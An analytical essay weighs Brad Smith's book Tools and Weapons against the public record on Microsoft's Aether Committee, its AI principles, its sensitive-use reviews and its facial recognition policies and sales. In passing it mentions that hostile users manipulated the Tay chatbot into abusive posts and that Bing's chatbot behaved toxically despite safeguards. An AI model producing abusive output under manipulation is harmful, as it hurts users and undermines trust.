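# Microsoft's Aether Committee in Brad Smith's Tools and Weapons, compared with the public record

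## The book, its authors and its value as evidence

In *Tools and Weapons*, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Carol Ann Browne, a communications executive at the company, give an insider's account of a decade of disputes over digital technology. Penguin Press published the book on 10 September 2019, with a foreword by Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. About half of its sixteen chapters concern surveillance, privacy, cyberattacks and disinformation. Two others describe how Microsoft wrote ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it came to ask for laws on facial recognition. Few outsiders saw those decisions being made, so the two chapters are useful for understanding how Microsoft governed its AI, although Smith and Browne have a stake in how the story is told.

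### The argument

The title reflects a point Smith and Browne make in their introduction, that any tool can do good or harm. A broom can sweep the floor or hit someone over the head, they write, and a more powerful tool can do more of either. They conclude that companies whose technology changes the world must take responsibility for the results, and that governments must regulate, and do so faster than they have so far, because companies cannot manage those results alone.

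Much of the case comes from Microsoft's own past. In the late 1990s the US Department of Justice and twenty states sued the company under antitrust law and tried to break it up. Smith became general counsel in 2002 and spent most of a decade settling the disputes that remained. In the final chapter, Smith and Browne list the lessons he took from this. A powerful company should accept that the public expects more of it, listen to critics before small problems grow, and work from principles it can state in public. They also write that no major industry in three centuries has successfully regulated everything about itself. They grant that governments might overregulate technology, but they think this is unlikely and see a greater risk that governments will act too slowly.

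Smith and Browne propose to address slow lawmaking with a method from software development. A software company often releases a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features to be useful, then collects feedback and adds to it. Legislators would similarly pass a limited rule, learn from how it operates, and add provisions later. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, discussed the idea in its publication-day review under the heading "minimum viable regulation". According to the passage quoted in the review, officials must still consult broadly and be confident of their answers to "at least a limited set of important questions".

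Smith gave an example when he spoke to Todd Bishop of GeekWire about the book. He argued that nobody can say today what a broad facial recognition law should contain in five years, but that legislators could already require any company offering a facial recognition service to make it available for testing. Testers would compare the products much as the magazine *Consumer Reports* compares washing machines. Buyers would see which products made biased errors, and the companies that reduced bias fastest would win business. Bishop asked whether governments might then move fast and break things, as technology companies had. Smith called the risk real but said the problem at the time was that governments moved too slowly.

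The example suits the method well, because testers can measure bias and sellers have a commercial reason to reduce it once customers can see the figures. A testing law would not restrain mass surveillance, because a government that wants to track its citizens benefits from an accurate system. Smith seems to accept this. In an interview with David Kirkpatrick published in Worth, he asked for testing and, separately, for clear limits on how anyone may use the technology. Another weakness of the method is that a narrow first law will remain narrow unless legislators return to it.

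Critics in 2019 mostly pressed a blunter version of that worry. Barry Lynn, who directed the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that supports antitrust action against large technology companies, told Time that governments have always regulated corporations until "they cease being dangerous to the public". Limited first steps fall well short of that. Danny O'Brien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was disappointed but unsurprised that Smith opposed breaking up the biggest companies. An NPR report, WHYY's *Microsoft president*, added an awkward fact from Microsoft's home state of Washington, where the company had resisted one facial recognition bill that year and backed a less restrictive one. (NPR disclosed that Microsoft was among its sponsors.)

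Other critics asked whom the proposals would help. Dipayan Ghosh, a Harvard researcher who had worked at Facebook, told Time that Microsoft was advertising its own virtue while "throwing the competition under the bus". Williams (2019), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on holding big tech to account*, made the same point more mildly, saying that Smith's vision played to Microsoft's strengths and might hurt rivals that depended more on advertising. Smith replied that people should judge the idea before attacking the person who proposed it, and that Microsoft also had a significant advertising business. He told Bishop that new rules would eventually reach virtually every part of the company.

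That reply is a fair defence of the policy, because a rule can be good for both Microsoft and the public. It is a weaker defence of the book's narrative, which readers cannot simply weigh as a proposal because they have to decide whether to believe it.

### The AI chapters and the Aether Committee

Chapter 11, "Don't Ask What Computers Can Do, Ask What They Should Do", covers AI and ethics. Chapter 12 covers facial recognition, and its title is a question about whether faces deserve the same protection as phones. These two chapters are twenty pages each, in a book of about three hundred. Chapter 13 covers AI and jobs.

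An updated paperback followed in September 2021. Smith and Browne revised the text throughout and added three chapters, on cybersecurity, on technology and nation-states, and on technology in the pandemic. None of the new chapters is about AI ethics. The cybersecurity chapter opens with the SolarWinds attack, according to MIT CSAIL's *Microsoft President and Vice Chair Brad Smith details navigating the delicate dance*, an account of a talk Smith gave at the university. Russian hackers hid malicious code in a routine software update and got into about a hundred companies, including Microsoft, and about a dozen government agencies.

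When Smith writes about how Microsoft handled AI ethics, he is describing arrangements he helped set up. He co-founded the Aether Committee, the company's internal advisory body on AI ethics. Its members come from the research, engineering, legal and policy staff, and they advise Microsoft's leaders on difficult questions about what AI to build and whom to sell it to. Smith also helped develop the company's six AI principles, which are general commitments, such as fairness and accountability, for its work on AI. On Microsoft's own podcast, he described the principles as a joint effort between his department and researchers under Harry Shum and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research, 2020).

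### What an executive's memoir can show

Smith had an unusually good view of Microsoft's decisions because he took part in them. He joined the company in 1993 to run its European legal team from Paris, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made him president in 2015. When the book came out, he was also chief legal officer. Browne, who managed how Smith presented the decisions publicly, joined in 2010. By 2020 she was senior director of external relations and executive communications, and Microsoft's page for the book now lists her as Smith's chief of staff, in charge of his external relations, executive communications and daily business operations. According to Time, the two wrote the 90,000-word manuscript in less than six months, with Smith working through Browne's edits.

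That closeness makes the book useful. Nadella's senior leadership team, ten people in 2019, met on Friday mornings in his conference room, and Bishop noted that the book includes scenes from its meetings in which Nadella stops the discussion and changes its course. Press releases do not usually contain such scenes. A reader can learn from them who was in the room, what they argued about and in what order things happened. Smith also wrote within a year or two of many of the events, when his colleagues remembered them and could object, although most of those colleagues still worked for Microsoft.

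The book is also good evidence of the reasons Microsoft was willing to give. When employees objected to the company's work for US immigration authorities, Smith answered that technology companies should not police an elected government. "No one elected us," he writes. Chuck Cosson quotes the passage sympathetically in *Tool Without A Handle*. The passage cannot establish how much this argument influenced the decision compared with, say, the value of government contracts, because an executive with either motive could have written the same sentence.

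Missing cases are a bigger problem. If an executive recounts a sale that the company refused on ethical grounds, the reader learns that it refused at least once, but not what share of doubtful requests it refused. Working that out would require a list of all such requests, including those the company approved without much debate. Authors choose vivid or instructive stories, and an author who still works for the company has further reasons to leave some out. Smith also owed Microsoft confidentiality as its top lawyer, so the book is most likely to have gaps about legal advice and the details of customers' business.

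Admissions of error deserve more weight than self-praise because they usually do the author some harm, though how much varies. Smith writes that Microsoft made more than its share of mistakes in the antitrust years and that he was responsible in some way for almost all of them. This is a generous admission, but it concerns disputes that had ended long before, at a company worth more than a trillion dollars by 2019, and it sets up a story of recovery. An equally frank paragraph about a customer Microsoft was still serving would have been riskier to print and better evidence of his candour.

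### How reviewers judged its candour

Smith told Kirkpatrick that he and Browne had not wanted "one more self-serving book" and had tried to be candid and introspective. Their British publisher went further and promised that the book was "in no way a self-glorifying 'Microsoft memoir'", but publishers have a commercial interest in making such claims.

Most reviews were favourable. GeekWire's publication-day reviewer enjoyed the anecdotes from the Obama and Trump White Houses and thought that Smith did not pretend to have all the answers. In a review also titled *Tools and Weapons*, AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to AI, challenged readers to name another technology leader who so openly admits the damage technology has done. Two of the review's examples may be accurate, but they did not require Smith to say anything uncomfortable about his own company. One is Microsoft's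 chagrin at learning that the National Security Agency had been tapping data as it moved between data centres, which made Microsoft one of the injured parties. The other is Smith's criticism of Facebook for failing to prevent foreign interference in elections.

Cosson was better placed than most to judge the book because he had worked at Microsoft in 2006, when Congress and the press were attacking American internet companies over censorship in China, and had worked on those issues himself. He observes that political candidates often publish a book, with professional help, to tell their life story and set out their positions. *Tools and Weapons* "is essentially that, but for a corporation". He still thinks Smith and Browne deserve credit for taking on hard questions and for being open about what they have learned and, at the book's best moments, about what they are still wrestling with. But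 he also finds "a bit too much of the corporate communications polish" in places, and calls some of the prescriptions "a bit anodyne", as though bringing people together to discuss a problem were the same as solving it. His praise and his complaint are compatible, since a campaign book can be thoughtful and sincere even though its purpose is to win support for the candidate.

Max Jentsch, then a recent graduate in foreign policy, liked the book very much but had a different complaint. In his American University review, also titled *Tools and Weapons*, he objects that the book spends too long on how fast and effective the private sector is compared with government, and offers too few ways to correct the imbalance. He writes that voters should fix a gridlocked Congress and that large corporations should not work around it. Still, he ends the review less apprehensive than before about how much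 power a few technology companies hold, which is some evidence that the book is persuasive, whether or not it is accurate.

The most telling criticism came in GeekWire's second review of the book, by someone who worked on security and privacy at Microsoft from 2000 to 2010 as part of its Security Response Center. The reviewer wanted legislators to read the book and admired its treatment of privacy, but found it weaker on security. According to the review, Smith describes Microsoft's successes against attackers but leaves out the outside researchers, organisations and partners who did much of that work alongside the company. "If you only read this book, you wouldn't know that," the reviewer wrote. The reviewer did not accuse Smith of any false statement, and could spot the omission only because of ten years of doing this work at Microsoft. None of these reviewers claimed comparable inside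 knowledge of the Aether Committee.

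## The Aether Committee and the six AI principles

Microsoft's six AI principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Smith and Browne describe how the company developed them in their chapter on AI and ethics. According to the AI and Faith review, accountability comes last and matters most. The review does not mention the Aether Committee, so it doesn't show how large a part the committee plays in the book's account. Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who has chaired the committee, gives a much fuller description. Microsoft's own documents add dates and job descriptions, but they are not always consistent with his account.

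### From an essay to six principles

In a June 2016 essay in Slate, Nadella argued that people should worry less about whether AI was good or evil and more about the values of the people and institutions creating it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) cites this essay as the first draft of the principles, which the company formally adopted in 2018. The six final principles appeared that January in *The Future Computed*, a book Microsoft released online with a foreword by Smith and Shum. Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018) pointed out that most discussion of rules for AI was then taking place inside the technology industry.

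The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* instead traces the principles to the failure of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Hostile users manipulated Tay into posting abusive remarks, and Microsoft apologised. Both accounts can be right, since the essay shows where the ideas began and a public embarrassment would help explain why the company spent two years turning them into policy.

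Most of the principles describe a property that an AI system should have. For example, Microsoft now says that transparency requires systems to be understandable and that inclusiveness requires them to empower everyone. Accountability, by contrast, is a duty of people, who "should be accountable for AI systems", which helps explain its rank. If a hiring tool turns out to be biased, it violates the fairness principle, but somebody still has to fix it and answer to the rejected applicants.

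Smith and Browne ask in the book whether computers will remain accountable to people, and whether the people who design them will "remain accountable to everyone else". In *How Do We Best Govern AI?*, his foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), Smith called accountability the bedrock of the other principles and added that people who design and operate AI cannot be accountable unless their decisions are subject to the rule of law. This argument supports the book's case for regulation, because no company committee can meet that standard by itself. Aether could help keep people in control of Microsoft's systems, but its members worked for Microsoft and advised the company's executives.

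By 2026 Microsoft had added transparency to accountability as the foundation of the other four principles, as shown in a diagram on the web page for its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The pairing makes sense because outsiders can hardly hold a company responsible for a system that nobody will explain to them.

In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its own MAI models, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The six principles are commitments about how the company develops and sells AI, whereas the code concerns how the models should behave.

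### The committee's beginnings

According to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website, he and Smith founded the committee in 2016, and 2017 was its first year. Microsoft's 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI* also gives 2016 as the founding date, but elsewhere Microsoft has written that it launched the committee in 2017. Press coverage followed in 2018, when Horvitz described the committee's work at a conference in Pittsburgh on 9 April. Slides that Horvitz used in 2022 quote a company announcement of the committee, which described it as a group of senior leaders from across Microsoft.

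These dates are consistent if Smith and Horvitz agreed to create the committee in 2016, it began regular work in 2017, and Microsoft publicised it in 2018. The order affects who deserves credit for the principles. Horvitz's website lists developing and refining them among the committee's efforts, which is plausible for the 2018 version. But Nadella's essay appeared in mid-2016, so the committee probably inherited the first draft.

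Aether originally stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and Microsoft later added "effects" to the name. Working groups, each co-chaired by experts in its subject, did much of the detailed work. In 2020 Microsoft listed six of them, covering sensitive uses, bias and fairness, the explanation of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. The groups also helped produce software, including FairLearn, which helps data scientists measure and improve a model's fairness, and InterpretML, which helps them explain its behaviour. The working group on sensitive uses matters most for the book's stories about customers, because it examined particular products and sales.

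### How a sensitive use reached the top

In its first year, this working group proposed criteria for deciding which AI applications needed special review before deployment. An application counts as a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of three things. The examples below come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

- **Injury:** causing a person significant physical or psychological harm. A safety alert system in a factory could do this if it failed.
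- **Legal position or life opportunities:** affecting someone's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare. One example is a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- **Human rights:** restricting rights such as privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly or freedom from discrimination. Cameras with computer vision in public spaces could discourage people from assembling.

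The word "misuse" means that a product team cannot avoid review by saying it intended a harmless use. Meeting one of the tests leads to a review, but not necessarily a refusal. Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that answers questions about users' health, went through a review before its release to selected American adults in May 2026.

Horvitz's website calls the definition "remarkably stable", and the 2026 report uses the same three tests. But the report applies them to any "foreseeable" use or misuse, while Horvitz's version requires a significant probability of harm. Read literally, the newer wording is easier to meet, since people can foresee misuse that is unlikely to happen, though Microsoft may simply have been summarising.

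While Aether ran the Sensitive Uses review, a group of specialists from several fields examined each case in depth, compared it with earlier decisions, and wrote guidance for the product team. If a case was difficult or new, the working group presented it to the full committee, whose members commented and refined the advice. When questions remained, Aether took a summary to the senior leadership team, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

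An invented case shows how this might have worked. Suppose that in 2018 a city housing agency asks Microsoft for a system that ranks applicants for subsidised flats by how likely they are to pay the rent. The request meets the test on life opportunities because the ranking would affect access to housing. It might also meet the human rights test if the agency's past records reflect discrimination. The sales team refers the request to the working group before signing anything. The reviewers ask which records would be used to train the system and whether the agency might later use the scores to decide whom to evict. They also look up their advice on an earlier credit-scoring tool.

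They can follow that precedent to check the system for bias. It doesn't cover whether Microsoft should sell a ranking to a public agency that gives rejected applicants no way to appeal, so they take the case to the full committee. Its members disagree, and Aether sends the senior leadership team three options. Microsoft could refuse the sale, approve it without conditions, or approve it only if a caseworker makes every decision, applicants can appeal, and the agency never uses the scores for evictions. The executives choose the conditional sale, and Microsoft's lawyers write the conditions into the contract.

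The people applying for flats take no part in any of these meetings. The review also depends on someone in sales recognising that the request is sensitive. Microsoft later tried to reduce the risk of missed cases. According to its training course on AI governance, the company expects every employee to report sensitive uses, and managers nominate "Responsible AI Champs" in engineering and sales groups to help identify them.

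### "Significant sales have been cut off"

At the Pittsburgh conference in April 2018, Horvitz said that the committee "has teeth". Boyle quoted him in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* as saying that "significant sales have been cut off". Horvitz said that in other sales Microsoft had set written limits on what the customer could do, including a ban on using its pattern recognition for face recognition. So Microsoft did make conditional sales like the invented one.

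His remark about lost sales could mean that Microsoft stopped serving existing customers or that it turned new ones away. CIO Dive, a trade publication, added a clarification to its article about the talk, which now refers to terminated sales to "potential customers". This suggests that Microsoft had refused new business, although a company cannot terminate a sale it has not made. CIO Dive does not say who asked for the change, and the Microsoft statement it printed explains the committee's purpose without mentioning sales.

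Cutting off an existing customer would be stronger evidence of commitment than refusing a prospective one, because the company would lose money it already receives, not just money it might have earned, and might face a dispute over the contract. Neither Boyle's summary nor CIO Dive's article names a customer or an amount. Smith later disclosed one case, in which Microsoft turned down a police force in California.

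The word "teeth" also needs some qualification. Horvitz said the committee made recommendations, which went as high as senior leadership. In its training course, Microsoft calls the senior leadership team "the final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters. The committee's advice clearly had some influence, since Horvitz credits the reviews on his website with leading Microsoft to decline or limit particular deals. But he gives no examples of executives rejecting the advice, so it is hard to tell how far they would follow it when a large contract was at stake.

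Smith co-founded the committee and belonged to the leadership team that received its advice, so the committee's involvement in a refused sale does not make the decision independent of him.

### What moved in 2019

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, formerly the committee's chief counsel, came to lead it. The new office took over the Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft also made it responsible for writing company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow responsible practices, and helping to shape public policy. The office worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into specific requirements for product teams.

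The handover probably explains a disagreement about when the reviews began. In his 2023 foreword, Smith wrote that Microsoft founded the review programme in 2019. Horvitz says Aether had already set it up, using criteria from 2017. Horvitz's date fits the other evidence better, because if the committee's advice had already led Microsoft to stop some sales by April 2018, it must have been reviewing sales by then.

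The choice of date also affects the figures, because totals that start in 2019 leave out the sales Horvitz was talking about. Smith counted roughly 600 completed reviews by May 2023. In its 2026 report, Microsoft counted more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. The report divides the latest cases by type but not by outcome, and none of these figures shows how often Microsoft refused a request. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similar systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and nearly 30% were products built for particular customers.

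### Aether after the handover

Aether kept its advisory role and concentrated on new problems. A 2019 project developed technical methods for certifying where a piece of media came from and whether anyone had altered it. That work led to Project Origin, a partnership with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times, and later to an industry coalition that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content.

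The committee also organised what it called Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spent weeks or months examining an emerging technology and reported to senior leadership. Two of these covered early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the experts assessed what a system could do, identified worrying behaviour, and recommended safeguards and further research. The product teams working with Copilot and GPT-4 received this guidance months before the models became generally available.

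Early advice did not guarantee a cautious release. In early 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that the chatbot's safeguards had failed to stop it from behaving "like a toxic creep". He also cited a recording, reviewed by the newsletter Platformer, in which a Microsoft vice president told staff in late 2022 of very high pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get the newest models to customers quickly. Horvitz's website does not include the GPT-4 study's recommendations. The experts may have missed the problems that appeared in Bing, or executives may have heard a warning and gone ahead.

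Meyer was writing because Microsoft had just laid off its ethics and society team. That team, which was separate from the Aether Committee, helped product teams understand how to apply the principles, while Aether advised the company's leaders and the Office of Responsible AI set the rules. Microsoft answered that it had put more people responsible for the principles in its product teams and had expanded the office. Two months later, Smith said nearly 350 people at Microsoft were working on responsible AI.

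Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, doubted that the arrangement would last without the extra central team. Her concern has some merit even if Microsoft's numbers are right. An ethics specialist who works for a product team may find it harder to object to a launch when that team is under pressure to ship.

### Its place in the 2025 and 2026 reports

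Microsoft still presented Aether as one of three central bodies for governing AI in the training course, which was online in 2024, alongside the senior leadership team and the Office of Responsible AI. In the 2025 report, Microsoft gave the committee a smaller place, listing it with several other expert teams, including the one that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, and explaining Aether's role in a footnote. A Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and Scott, handled executive oversight and met every quarter.

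The 2026 report gives a similar account of the council, the division leaders below it and the board committee that receives regular updates. Neither that account nor Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that announced the report, mentions Aether. The omission suggests that Aether is no longer central to how Microsoft explains its governance of AI. It does not show that Microsoft disbanded the committee, since a company can keep an advisory group without describing it in public.

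The Office of Responsible AI now also does work that resembles Aether's later role. In 2025 it launched an Emerging Technologies programme to study new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember their users or operate a computer, and to advise product teams on these capabilities before the company has formal rules for them.

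## Facial recognition: proposed laws and refused sales

A facial recognition system measures features of a face, such as the distance between the pupils and the edge of the jaw, and compares them with measurements from stored photographs. It can confirm someone's identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or identify a stranger by searching a database. Microsoft's hardest decisions concerned searches for strangers, especially by the police. Smith told Worth that no other issue in his quarter century in the technology sector had "exploded politically" like this one.

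In two blog posts in 2018, Smith worked out most of the policy that he and Browne defend in the twelfth chapter of their 2019 book. The book also reuses some of the posts' wording. The broom example in its introduction comes from the July post, and the chapter's title repeats a question from the December one.

### From questions to proposals

Smith published Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* in July 2018, weeks after an outcry over the company's contract with the US immigration agency. He argued that only a government can effectively manage its own use of a technology, and that problems would remain if one company changed its practices but its competitors did not. He asked Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission and suggested initial questions, including whether the law should set a minimum accuracy for these systems, whether companies should need consent before they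 collect images of people's faces, and what rights people should have after a system misidentifies them.

By December, Smith no longer wanted to wait for a commission. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he urged governments to start passing laws in 2019 and made four main proposals.

- Testing: companies would explain what their systems can and cannot do, and would let independent testers measure accuracy and bias and publish the results.
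- Human review: a qualified person would check the computer's result before an organisation made a decision that could harm someone or affect their rights, freedom or privacy.
- Notice: organisations that identify consumers by their faces would have to display a conspicuous notice. Anyone who then entered the premises, or went on using the website, would count as having consented.
- Police surveillance: officers could use the technology to follow a specified person through public places only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury.

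Cosson's review and GeekWire's interview with Smith show that he defends testing, public notice and limits on government surveillance in the book. Neither mentions human review, so the December post is the evidence for that proposal. Smith told GeekWire that in the chapter he treats notice as a first step, with stronger protections for consent to follow.

The December proposals left some of the questions from July unanswered. They set no minimum accuracy and offered no new remedy for people whom a system misidentifies. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that receives money from Microsoft, raised both points when Smith presented the proposals there on 6 December. Smith preferred to wait a couple of years to see whether informed buyers could solve the accuracy problem, and to add requirements if they could not, according to the transcript (Brookings Institution,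 *Facial Recognition*, 2018). He did not say what a misidentified person should be able to do in the meantime.

Smith made a better case for the testing law. He pointed out that one influential state could change the whole market by passing it, because once a company opened its service to testers there, buyers everywhere could read the results. The law would also fill a gap in existing testing, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had just tested 127 algorithms from 45 companies, but some companies had not submitted theirs. Microsoft's algorithms came at or near the top, so the company had little to fear from a law that forced its rivals to take part.

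### The facial recognition principles

Smith also announced six principles for Microsoft's own facial recognition business. They are separate from the six AI principles, although three of the names are the same. Microsoft (2018) republished the list on 17 December and aimed to put the principles into practice by the end of March 2019.

1. Fairness: Microsoft will work to develop and deploy the technology in a way that "strives to treat all people fairly".
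2. Transparency: it will document and explain what the technology can and cannot do.
3. Accountability: it will encourage and help customers to keep an appropriate level of human control over uses that may seriously affect people.
4. Non-discrimination: its terms of service will prohibit customers from using the technology for unlawful discrimination.
5. Notice and consent: it will encourage private-sector customers to tell people about the technology and obtain their consent.
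6. Lawful surveillance: it will advocate safeguards for democratic freedoms when the police conduct surveillance, and will not deploy the technology where it believes those freedoms would be at risk.

In PBS's *Brad Smith Pulls Back the Curtain on Microsoft* (2019), an interview about the book, Smith said that the company was already applying to itself the principles it wanted governments to turn into law. But he wanted the law to require human review and public notice, while Microsoft's own principles promised only to encourage customers to provide them, so a shop that provided neither would not have broken those principles.

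The sixth principle is the strictest because it commits Microsoft to refusing some business. It also leaves Microsoft to decide whether a proposed use would endanger democratic freedoms.

### The argument over a ban

The Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) answered Smith within a week in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018). The group agreed with him about the dangers but rejected his remedy, objecting that his proposals assume facial recognition will inevitably become widespread and that society can only deal with the consequences. It argued that people in a democracy should first decide "whether we want it at all".

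The ACLU also thought the safeguards would fail in practice. It argued that a notice on the door gives no real choice to someone whose only local grocery shop scans faces, and that police had often ignored similar emergency provisions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A rule about following specified individuals would still let a government scan everybody. Better accuracy would not remove the danger to people of colour and immigrants, because the police could point an accurate system at communities they already watched too closely. The group asked Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to support a federal moratorium on government use.

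Smith had written that the world of mass surveillance in George Orwell's *1984* was now possible "but not inevitable". However, he took the spread of facial recognition for granted. He compared it to a genie leaving a bottle, and Microsoft's post of 17 December referred to "the inevitable advances of this technology". The ACLU was therefore right about his starting point. His proposals would regulate police use, but they did not offer legislators the option of forbidding it.

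San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and California later barred police across the state from using it with body cameras. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, cited the state law as proof that this kind of surveillance "isn't inevitable".

In Brussels in January 2020, Smith argued for regulating facial recognition rather than banning it. The European Commission was then considering a moratorium of up to five years on its use in public areas. The Japan Times (2020) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, supported a temporary ban. Smith said a ban would be like using a meat cleaver when a scalpel would do. He was reluctant to stop charities from using the technology to find missing children, and said the only way to improve a technology is to use it.

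The missing children are a serious argument against a moratorium on government use. Smith had written in December 2018 that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 of them in four days during a trial. A moratorium would have stopped that search unless legislators wrote an exception for it. His claim about learning through use is weaker, because researchers can find errors in laboratory tests without the risk that police use brings, where a mistake may lead officers to detain an innocent person.

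Smith warned about a "race to the bottom," and said at Brookings that without regulation companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and gaining market share. That is a good reason not to rely on voluntary restraint, but it is no reason to prefer regulation to a legal ban, which would also bind every seller.

### Three sales decisions

At a Stanford University conference in April 2019, Smith described how Microsoft had handled three requests. VOA republished Reuters' story on the talk as *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*.

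A law enforcement agency in California wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft refused. It had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people, because developers had trained the AI mostly on pictures of white men.

Microsoft also declined to put the technology on cameras covering the capital of a country classed as not free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly.

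Microsoft did agree to supply facial recognition to an American prison. Smith gave his reasons a month later in NPR's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He said that the system involved few enough people for Microsoft to be confident it would identify them correctly, and that staff could keep prisoners safer by knowing where each one was.

A facial recognition system makes more false matches when it scans more people. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches one innocent driver in every thousand with somebody in the suspect database. If the police scan 100,000 innocent drivers, it will wrongly flag about a hundred of them, and the officers at the roadside will not know any of them. In a prison with 800 inmates, the system already has a photograph of every inmate and only has to choose among them, and guards who know the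 prisoners can catch many of its mistakes.

Accuracy is only part of the problem in a prison. Smith's idea that people who dislike facial recognition can "vote with their feet" does not help inmates, who cannot leave. The principle on notice and consent does not help them either if the state runs the prison, because it covers only private-sector customers.

Smith's reasons for the two refusals also differ in how long they are likely to last. He told NPR that the technology was "just not ready" for traffic stops, whichever company supplied it. This was candid, given that Microsoft's product had just come near the top of a government test. It implies that Microsoft might reconsider once error rates fall. The objection to the camera network, by contrast, would grow stronger as the technology improved.

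The camera case is also relevant to the ACLU's complaint about general surveillance. Microsoft refused to help a foreign government watch a whole city, but the law Smith proposed for the United States set conditions only for following specified individuals. If the ACLU read the proposal correctly, Microsoft held itself to a stricter standard when it refused that sale than it asked Congress to impose on the American police.

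The reviews and interviews do not show which of these decisions the book recounts. Smith told the California story to PBS while promoting the book and mentioned refusals in "nondemocratic countries", but he did not say that either was in the book. Cosson and GeekWire discuss the facial recognition chapter without mentioning any of the three sales.

Outsiders also cannot check the refusals with the customers. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw declined to tell Reuters who the rejected buyers were, and Smith did not name the prison. Microsoft had a legitimate reason to protect confidential negotiations, but as a result nearly everything known about these cases comes from the company.

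### Who turned down the California police?

In his public accounts of the California case, Smith said that "we" turned the agency down, but did not say who made the decision. Microsoft's training material *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same case. In it, a law enforcement agency asks for facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they move around inside.

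An employee submitted all three requests for review, and they went to the Aether Committee's working group on sensitive uses. The group decided that Microsoft would not support the traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the wider "ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm when the system made mistakes. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which "decided not to pursue that scenario".

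The group did allow a trial inside the prison, provided that people kept appropriate control over the system, the agency trained its staff, and the two sides exchanged feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else.

The training material does not name California, but the cases probably match. In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* summarised a Microsoft report on governing AI. In that report, Microsoft said it had turned down a local California police department's use of real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. It called the use "premature", the same word as in the training material, and said the Sensitive Uses review had helped it conclude that the technology needed laws.

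If the cases do match, the prison that Smith mentioned at Stanford may have belonged to the agency he had turned down. This is plausible because county sheriffs in California commonly run jails as well as patrols. Smith presented the two decisions as separate, with one customer refused and another accepted. On this reading, Microsoft kept the customer and dropped the most dangerous part of the order. That is a sensible result of a review, but it shows less willingness to lose money than refusing the whole sale would.

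In both accounts, Microsoft objected to using facial recognition in traffic stops because it could misidentify people. But Smith told PBS that "we said no", whereas in the training material the agency gives up the idea after hearing Microsoft's concerns. Both may be true, since the agency would have had little to pursue once Microsoft refused. The training material leaves open what Microsoft would have done if the agency had insisted, and whether the senior leadership team would then have supported the working group.

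Some of the procedure in the training material may also come from a later period. It describes the Office of Responsible AI helping to assess the requests, but Microsoft formed that office in 2019, and Smith was already talking about the refusal in April of that year. The committee's own involvement is easier to believe, because Smith wrote in a Microsoft post in July 2018 that the company had turned down some facial recognition requests "based in part on input from the Aether Committee". He did not say which requests he meant, but he wrote this before the California story became a favourite example.

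### Police sales since 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft stopped offering facial recognition to American police departments. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology* that Smith promised no sales until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". IBM had left the business earlier that week, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before.

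Five months after comparing a ban on facial recognition to a meat cleaver, Smith banned Microsoft's sales of the technology to police. By his account, this ended no existing sales, because Microsoft was not selling it to any US police department at the time. But the promise closed a market that the company had deliberately kept open in 2018, when it published principles that did not rule out police sales.

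Cagle welcomed the announcements by the three companies, "as little and as late" as they might be. He also asked Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that he believed would legitimise police use of facial recognition. The ACLU particularly objected to a California bill that the company supported. The promise ends when Congress passes a suitable law, so a company that hopes to sell to the police again has a reason to want that law to be permissive.

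Smith's promise covered only police departments in the United States, so it did not rule out sales to foreign police forces. It also did not address customers who build their own facial recognition on Microsoft's general computing services. Smith had said in July 2018 that these customers were harder for the company to regulate.

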